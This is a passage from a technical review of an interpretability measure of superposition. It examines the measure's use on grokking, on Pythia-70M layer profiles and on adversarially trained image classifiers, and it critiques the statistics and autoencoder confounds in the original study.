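and the exponent κ is the LLC. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each of the d weights can move by a distance proportional to √ε. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2), and the LLC is d/2. If only three of ten weights affect the loss, the LLC is 1.5 instead of 5. Twice the LLC is therefore an effective number of parameters. The network in this experiment has 4,332 weights, so its LLC would be 2,166 if the loss rose quadratically in every direction.

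Researchers cannot measure this volume directly in a network of realistic size, so they estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises on average during a random walk near the trained weights. The theory applies to minima of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint may not be at one. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, measured how the LLC scales with problem difficulty in small models. Some experiments recovered known scaling laws and others deviated from the theory, so the LLC is not an established benchmark for F.

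In the modular addition experiment, F fell sharply when the network began to generalise. The LLC rose at first and then declined smoothly. Bereska and colleagues report a correlation of 0.908 between F and the LLC (p < 0.001). They place the transition at "epoch 60", which probably means the 60th checkpoint, at step 15,000. If an epoch had its usual meaning of one pass through the training data, 60 epochs would take only about 540 steps, enough for two checkpoints.

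Their explanation is that the network first memorises the training pairs, using many features in superposition like a lookup table, and needs far fewer features once it learns the rule for modular addition. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because the 100 checkpoints are not independent observations. They all come from one run, and each is the previous network after 250 more training steps.

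Two quantities that both decline during training will correlate even if nothing else connects them. For example, a quantity that falls linearly over 100 checkpoints has a correlation of 0.85 with one that stays constant except for a single drop after the 60th, which is not much lower than the reported 0.908.

The p-value is also too small because it treats the checkpoints as independent. If each measure had a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive checkpoints, a standard correction would reduce the 100 observations to about five independent ones, and p would be about 0.03. Even that correction assumes that the measures have no overall trend. A better test would correlate the changes between checkpoints, over several random seeds.

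The timing of the drop is more interesting than the correlation because the LLC shows no such sudden change, but the drop could have other causes. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) notes that some accounts of grokking emphasise regularisation, while others emphasise the circuits that the network forms. This network was trained with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. If its hidden activations became smaller at the transition, the change of scale alone could lower F.

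The measure may also be poorly suited to the geometry of the network's solution. Networks that grok modular addition often represent the numbers as points around circles. Shi and colleagues point out that each autoencoder latent is a single direction, and that a dictionary can split a curved representation into separate latents. If this network used circles, its F after the transition would depend on how many latents the autoencoder used for each circle.

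A useful control would be a network that memorises its training pairs but never generalises, for example because it has too few pairs. If F also fell sharply in this network, the drop would not be a sign of generalisation.

### Pythia-70M, layer by layer

Pythia-70M is a small language model with six layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a vector of 512 numbers per token that runs through the whole model. Bereska and colleagues measured F for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. They used existing autoencoders from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), each with 32,768 latents, or 64 per dimension.

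F was highest for the MLP outputs and lowest for the attention outputs. It rose in the early layers to a peak at the second MLP (MLP 1), fell in the middle layers, rose again, and fell at the end.

The paper gives two values of F for MLP 1. According to the text, 21,000 latents were active and F was 5,600, which is about 11 effective features per dimension. The figure caption gives a peak of 10,000, about 20 per dimension, and the text also mentions 20-fold compression shortly after the lower value. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The caption describes the higher value as 20 times the number of neurons, but 512 is the width of the MLP's output. The MLP has 2,048 hidden neurons, so the two values correspond to 2.7 and 4.9 effective features per neuron.

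Even the lower value is far above ψ = 1, but it is not comparable with most of the paper's other results, because those come from dictionaries with only four latents per neuron.

Such a discrepancy could arise because a few tokens can produce extremely large activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies this problem in models including Pythia-1.4B. Such activations could change F considerably. For example, if F is 10,000 and including one more token position adds a latent that takes 10% of the total activation, F falls to about 5,500 by the rule for adding a type. Shi and colleagues mention that Marks and colleagues, in an experiment on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2, excluded latents that fired mainly on the token at the beginning of a sequence. There is no evidence that such latents caused the gap between 5,600 and 10,000, but computing F with and without the first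 token would be an easy check.

Bereska and colleagues explain the differences between components by citing the view that MLPs store knowledge while attention routes information. Work by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia models, described by Shi and colleagues, gives some independent support for an early peak. It found that single neurons in the middle layers detect contexts such as French text. In the early layers, neurons that respond to a compound word also respond to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three such neurons could identify one compound word almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence of superposition, although they did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

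The pattern could also come from the autoencoders, since each component at each layer has its own. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained autoencoders with 196,608 latents on Pythia-2.8B. For the MLP in layer 4, the share of live latents was 96% at a penalty of 0.000035, 75% at 0.00002 and 43% at 0.00001. The number of live latents therefore varied by more than 100,000 with no change in the network. In layer 16, more than 99% were alive at every listed penalty from 0.00003 to 0.000075. Part of the rise and fall of F may therefore reflect how well each autoencoder trained.

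### Comparison with intrinsic dimension

Bereska and colleagues support their reading of the depth profile by comparing it with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a dataset's local shape. Points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the curve winds through all 512 dimensions. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) contrasts intrinsic dimension with linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to explain a given share of the variance. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 2.

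A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r^d, so when d is large, the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. Researchers can estimate d from the ratios of these distances without fitting an autoencoder.

The resulting numbers are hundreds of times smaller than an F of 5,600 or 10,000. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values mostly between 5 and 38 in models with widths from 768 to 4,096, regardless of model size.

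F can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension because F adds up activity over the whole dataset, whereas intrinsic dimension describes how the data can vary around one point. Suppose a layer has 1,000 equally common features and only one is active on each input, with varying strength. The activations then lie on 1,000 rays from the origin. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because each ray is a line, but F is 1,000 if every feature has its own latent. Since the two numbers can differ this much, a similar profile across layers does not show that F is an accurate feature count.

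The profiles are also only partly similar. Bereska and colleagues cite the "hunchback" shape that Ansuini and others found for intrinsic dimension, which rises to one peak and then declines, but F in Pythia-70M rises a second time.

Research on intrinsic dimension also includes controls that would be useful for F. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found a distinct peak in intrinsic dimension in trained language models, a much smaller one on random text, and none in untrained models. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) measured intrinsic and linear dimension in Pythia models of several sizes and found that shuffling the text lowered intrinsic dimension and raised linear dimension. It would be interesting to know whether F follows intrinsic or linear dimension, since a rise in F on shuffled text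 would be hard to interpret as the model using more meaningful features.

### Later uses of the measure

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published value of F for a language model larger than Pythia-70M, and no study by another research group that uses the measure. Bereska and colleagues list tests on models with billions of parameters as future work. Shi and colleagues discuss the measure in their survey and caution about autoencoder errors, but add no measurements.

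Researchers with similar questions have used other measures. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, cites Bereska and colleagues and trains autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, but counts the latents active at task-relevant positions. The study also measures how quickly the variance of the activations falls off across their principal axes, as a check that needs no autoencoder. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a different index of superposition in toy models.

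*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) tested for superposition in a transformer that forecasts time series. If the model compressed many sparse features into few dimensions, a larger dictionary should reconstruct its activations better and preserve more of its forecasting accuracy. Shi and colleagues report that enlarging the dictionary changed forecasting performance by only 0.214% on average, and that large parts of the dictionary stayed inactive. This test measures whether extra latents help the network do its task, which F does not measure.

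*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a raw count of 82,525 latents for Geneformer, a model with 1,152 dimensions trained on gene activity in single cells. From this count, it concludes that the model compresses its concepts more than 70-fold. But the latents come from separate autoencoders for 18 layers, with an average of about 4,585 per layer, or 4.0 per dimension. We would expect this average if each dictionary had four latents per dimension and nearly all of them were alive, so the count may mostly reflect the researchers' choice of dictionary size. The same dictionaries would also limit F to about 4 per dimension.

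Measuring F in a larger model would not be difficult, because published autoencoders already exist for models such as Gemma 2.

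## Adversarial training as a test of the measure

The largest set of experiments by Bereska and colleagues applies F to image classifiers trained to resist deliberate attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it but a person would not. A common way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small steps that increase the network's loss. After each step, it brings the total change back within a limit ε. For images, ε is usually the largest permitted change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training generates such examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

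### From interference to vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable because an attacker can exploit interference between features. Suppose a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker can change every feature's value by up to 0.1. Changing the feature itself shifts its reading by at most 0.1, but raising the other 100 features adds another 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Natural inputs are sparse and rarely activate so many of these features at once, so ordinary training does little to prevent this vulnerability.

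On this hypothesis, robust networks should perform worse because they could not use superposition and would therefore represent fewer features. In a brief test on toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

Bereska and colleagues infer that adversarial training should reduce superposition in all networks, and they test this with F. The test involves three separate claims:

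- Superposition can cause vulnerability.
- Robust networks have less superposition.
- F measures the overlap that attackers exploit.

Superposition could cause vulnerability even if some robust networks have a lot of it, because adversarial training might rearrange the overlaps between features or protect the network in some other way. A rise in F is evidence against the claim that robust networks have less superposition, but only if F measures superposition correctly.

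### The experiments

Bereska and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), varying the number of classes from 2 to 10. They used networks with a single hidden layer of 8 to 512 neurons or 8 to 64 convolutional filters to test the effect of width. They also trained ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with widths from a quarter of the standard to twice the standard. The autoencoders had the usual four latents per neuron and λ = 0.1.

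For each network, they fitted a straight line to F at several values of ε and divided the line's slope by F at ε = 0. A normalised slope of 1 means F is 30% higher at ε = 0.3 than without adversarial training.

F rose to as much as twice its original value in networks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in networks with ten. Each step up in complexity, from 2 to 3 to 5 to 10 classes, lowered the normalised slope by 0.745 ± 0.122. At ε = 0.3, the percentage change in F from its original value is therefore about 67 percentage points lower with ten classes than with two.

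Width had the opposite effect. In networks with one hidden layer, the normalised slope rose by 0.220 ± 0.037 for each unit of log width. The narrowest networks lost effective features at every number of classes, while the widest gained them even with ten.

Bereska and colleagues use "abundance" for the rise in the effective number of features on easy tasks or in wide networks, and "scarcity" for the fall on hard tasks or in narrow networks. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it has to prune features. They propose that the ratio of task demands to capacity determines which happens, but they varied the two separately and did not define a ratio that can be calculated for a new network.

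In ResNet-18, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features, F, by up to 50% in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers, and raised it up to fourfold in the late layers. At a quarter of the standard width, F no longer rose in the late layers and fell less in the early ones. The proposed reason is that small pixel changes easily disturb the simple patterns that early layers detect, while late layers can safely add features for more abstract properties.

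### Do the statistics agree with each other?

Dividing an estimate by its standard error should give roughly the reported test statistic.

| Effect on the normalised slope | Estimate | Error | Reported statistic | Estimate ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step up in class count | −0.745 | 0.122 | z = −6.14 | −6.1 |
| Log width, one hidden layer | 0.220 | 0.037 | z = 5.90 | 5.9 |
| Log width, ResNet-18 | 31.0 | 2.0 | t = 15.7 | 15.5 |
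| Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST | −1.467 | 0.156 | t = −2.405 | −9.4 |

The Fashion-MNIST comparison fails this check. A t of −2.405 implies a standard error of 0.61, about four times the reported 0.156. The reported effect size of −0.85 supports the larger value, since the test's 7 degrees of freedom imply eight differences and −0.85 × √8 ≈ −2.40, which is close to the reported t. The smaller error may come from weighting each slope by its precision, which in its simplest form ignores variation between the slopes. With an error of 0.61, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.91 to −0.02, so the evidence for a dataset effect is borderline.

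The same problem could affect the width slope for networks with one hidden layer. Bereska and colleagues report no test of whether this slope differs between conditions, and if its standard error were also four times too small, z would be only about 1.5. For class count, they found significant differences between conditions and used a model that allows for them.

The ResNet-18 figures are inconsistent in a different way. With four widths, a t of 15.7 implies that the line explains 99.2% of the variance, but the reported figure is 92.9%. The last two digits may have been swapped. If 92.9% is correct, t is about 5.1 and p is about 0.04 instead of 0.004.

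The ResNet-18 slopes also cannot refer to attacks of up to ε = 0.3, the range given for the experiments. The widest network has a slope of nearly 80, which at ε = 0.3 would make F about 25 times its original value, yet F rose no more than fourfold in any layer. A maximum ε of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, would raise F to about 3.5 times its original value. The attack settings also suggest a maximum below 0.3, because ten steps of 2/255 can change a pixel by at most 0.078 from its starting point. If the maximum was 8/255, the effect of width at the strongest attack is about 15 times as large in ResNet-18 as in the networks with one hidden layer, although the slopes of 31.0 and 0.220 suggest a factor of 140.

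### Averages that hide the layers

Bereska and colleagues calculate one slope per network, weighting each layer by its number of parameters. In a standard ResNet-18, the last two of the four stages contain about 94% of the parameters. The late layers therefore almost entirely determine the positive slope, and the halving of F in the early layers hardly affects it.

The weighting also affects the smaller networks differently. In the multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers, F falls most in the first layer, which has about 91% of the weight. In the matching convolutional network, F falls most in the second layer, but the fully connected layer after it has more than 90% of the weight. An unweighted average could change the trend for both networks.

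A straight-line fit can also miss an effect. Bereska and colleagues report that in some networks F rose at ε = 0.1 but was below its original level at 0.3. If F at the four attack strengths were 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 times its original value, the slope would be zero despite the 50% rise.

They list this as one of several patterns they cannot explain. Another is that the gap between F on clean inputs and F on attacked inputs varies unpredictably. Multilayer perceptrons sometimes had a lower F with two classes than with three, contrary to the complexity hypothesis. The results were also weaker for multilayer perceptrons (p ≈ 0.09) than for convolutional networks (p < 0.02).

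F could also fall because a network has learned less, as it might under dropout. A network with eight hidden neurons may be unable to learn ten classes under strong attacks. Bereska and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean or attacked images for these networks, so it is unclear whether those with a lower F were robust or had failed to train.

### Can superposition cause vulnerability?

The best evidence that it can is from a study that does not use F. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers to identify which of k classes had the most evidence in the input. The network compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = W_e x, then scores each class c as w_c · h. When k exceeds m, the class directions w_c must overlap.

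For an attack that moves an input from class s to class t, the most effective change δ of a given length is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes if their directions overlap with w_t − w_s. PGD does not use this formula, but the changes it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones.

The correct class can be computed from the input, so Stevinson and colleagues could exclude attacks that changed the correct class. When m equalled k, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. The table shows accuracy under attack at higher ratios and results from an independent replication in 2026.

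| k/m | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The decline with k/m replicated at both widths. Stevinson and colleagues also say that wider networks are more robust at the same ratio, but that claim did not replicate consistently, and it does not hold at a ratio of 1 in their own results. The replication used longer training and a stronger attack, which may explain some of the differences.

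Overlap also explains why an attack on one network can work on another. When the training data didn't determine how the class directions were arranged, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence is more mixed in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and again found that overlap between class directions predicted the side effects of attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But accuracy under attack was low at every width (11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten).

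Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1% over the same range, so the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Reducing overlap in this layer changed the form of the attacks without making them less successful. Superposition could still be the cause, because earlier layers may have it too. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

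*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a related cause of adversarial vulnerability that does not depend on the number of features. If a few neurons or directions dominate a layer, the network can become very sensitive to changes along them. This vulnerability persisted under adversarial training.

### Do robust networks have less superposition?

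Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons at different levels of sparsity. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attack, and adversarial training lowered the Frobenius ratio at a given sparsity. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

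The Frobenius ratio could fall just because the columns of W get shorter. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* addresses this by counting the columns longer than 0.01. Adversarial training reduced this count at all four sparsity levels tested, but the author chose those levels because the effect was consistent there.

A second experiment in the same paper used 30 strong features and 70 weak ones with values 30 times smaller. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This is not very surprising, because the permitted attack was roughly five to eight times as large as the value of an active weak feature, so an attacker could erase or fake any of them. A weak feature also contributes only about 1/900 as much to the squared error as a strong one.

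For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used autoencoder error as a stand-in for superposition. They trained TopK autoencoders on ResNet-18 models that other researchers had adversarially trained on 1,000-class ImageNet. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on the more robust models. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as less superposition and could not think of another change that would lower the error.

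One such change is a smaller number of active features per input. Suppose two layers have only perpendicular features, so neither has superposition. If 8 features are active per input in the first layer and 32 in the second, an autoencoder with 8 active latents can reconstruct the first layer perfectly but not the second. The ImageNet result therefore shows that robust networks' activations are easier to reconstruct with few active latents, which may or may not mean less superposition.

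It does not necessarily conflict with the fourfold rise of F in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 either. Bereska and colleagues would expect F to fall on ImageNet, which is a much harder task. Computing F for the ImageNet models would test their explanation on networks they did not train.

### Could the autoencoders produce the two regimes?

At least some of the pattern could come from the autoencoders. Because the penalty's weight λ was fixed, larger activations should raise F and smaller ones should lower it. Adversarial training could therefore produce the pattern by making activations larger in wide networks and smaller in narrow ones. This is less likely in ResNet-18, whose batch normalisation limits changes in scale. Gorton and Lewis found somewhat different activation distributions in models trained against attacks of different sizes, and standardised the activations before training their autoencoders.

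Dictionary size is another possible cause, because the experiments on width also vary it. With four latents per neuron, a network with 8 hidden neurons gets 32 latents and one with 512 gets 2,048. If F is already 20 in the narrow network, it can rise by at most 60% before it reaches the limit of 32. F may have much more room to rise in the wide network, whose autoencoder also has more spare latents that could split features.

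The attacked inputs may also raise F. Bereska and colleagues fit each line to measurements on both clean and attacked inputs, and they attack each network with the ε used to train it, so the inputs change along with the network. In the last stage of the ImageNet ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis found that PGD raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351. The increase in earlier stages was at most about 40%. The number of latents active on one input is not F, but the increase in the last stage shows that attacks can strongly affect latents in late layers without any change in the network. Fitting the lines to clean inputs alone would avoid this problem.

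Weaker neural collapse could also explain the rise in late layers, without any defensive features. In neural collapse, a classifier that fits its task tightly gives all images of one class nearly the same activation vector. If an ordinary ResNet-18 does this in its last layer, an autoencoder needs only about ten latents for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Adversarial training makes the task harder, so the vectors may stay more spread out, which would raise F. If wide networks normally collapse more completely, adversarial training would also raise F more in them.

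Bereska and colleagues report neither explained variance nor the number of live latents for these autoencoders, so it is hard to say how much each effect contributes. Comparing F on clean inputs at equal explained variance would rule some of them out.

### Does F measure the overlap that attackers use?

None of the studies that link superposition to vulnerability measured F, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would track the harmful overlap. One is that F depends only on activation shares, not on the angles between feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, where the first two have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for the third class unchanged if that class has the direction (1, 1)/√2, but changes it strongly if the direction is (1, −1)/√2. With three equally active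 features, F is 3 and ψ is 1.5 in both cases.

Even a correct count of features per neuron can rise while vulnerability falls, as happened in Gorton and Lewis's toy models when features formed opposite pairs. Each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up many small overlaps. Robust models were also often less vulnerable than one would expect from their number of features per neuron.

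F can also greatly understate how many features a network drops. In the experiment with 30 strong and 70 weak features, the ordinary model kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels, while the robust one kept 30. If every represented feature has a column of the same length and a latent of its own, the weak features account for only 7% of the ordinary model's total activation. F therefore falls only 27%, from about 41 to 30, when the number of features falls by 70%.

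A rise in F also does not necessarily mean that there is superposition. With four latents per neuron, F cannot exceed 4N, so a layer where it rises fourfold must have started with ψ at or below 1. By the definition Bereska and colleagues use, the late layers with the largest increases therefore had no superposition before adversarial training. Their published graphs show F only relative to its starting value, so we cannot tell from them whether ψ ever exceeded 1 in these layers.

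Adversarially trained toy models would allow a direct test, because W gives the overlaps and the activations give F. One could train models on features of unequal strength and check whether F or the overlaps better predict accuracy under attack.
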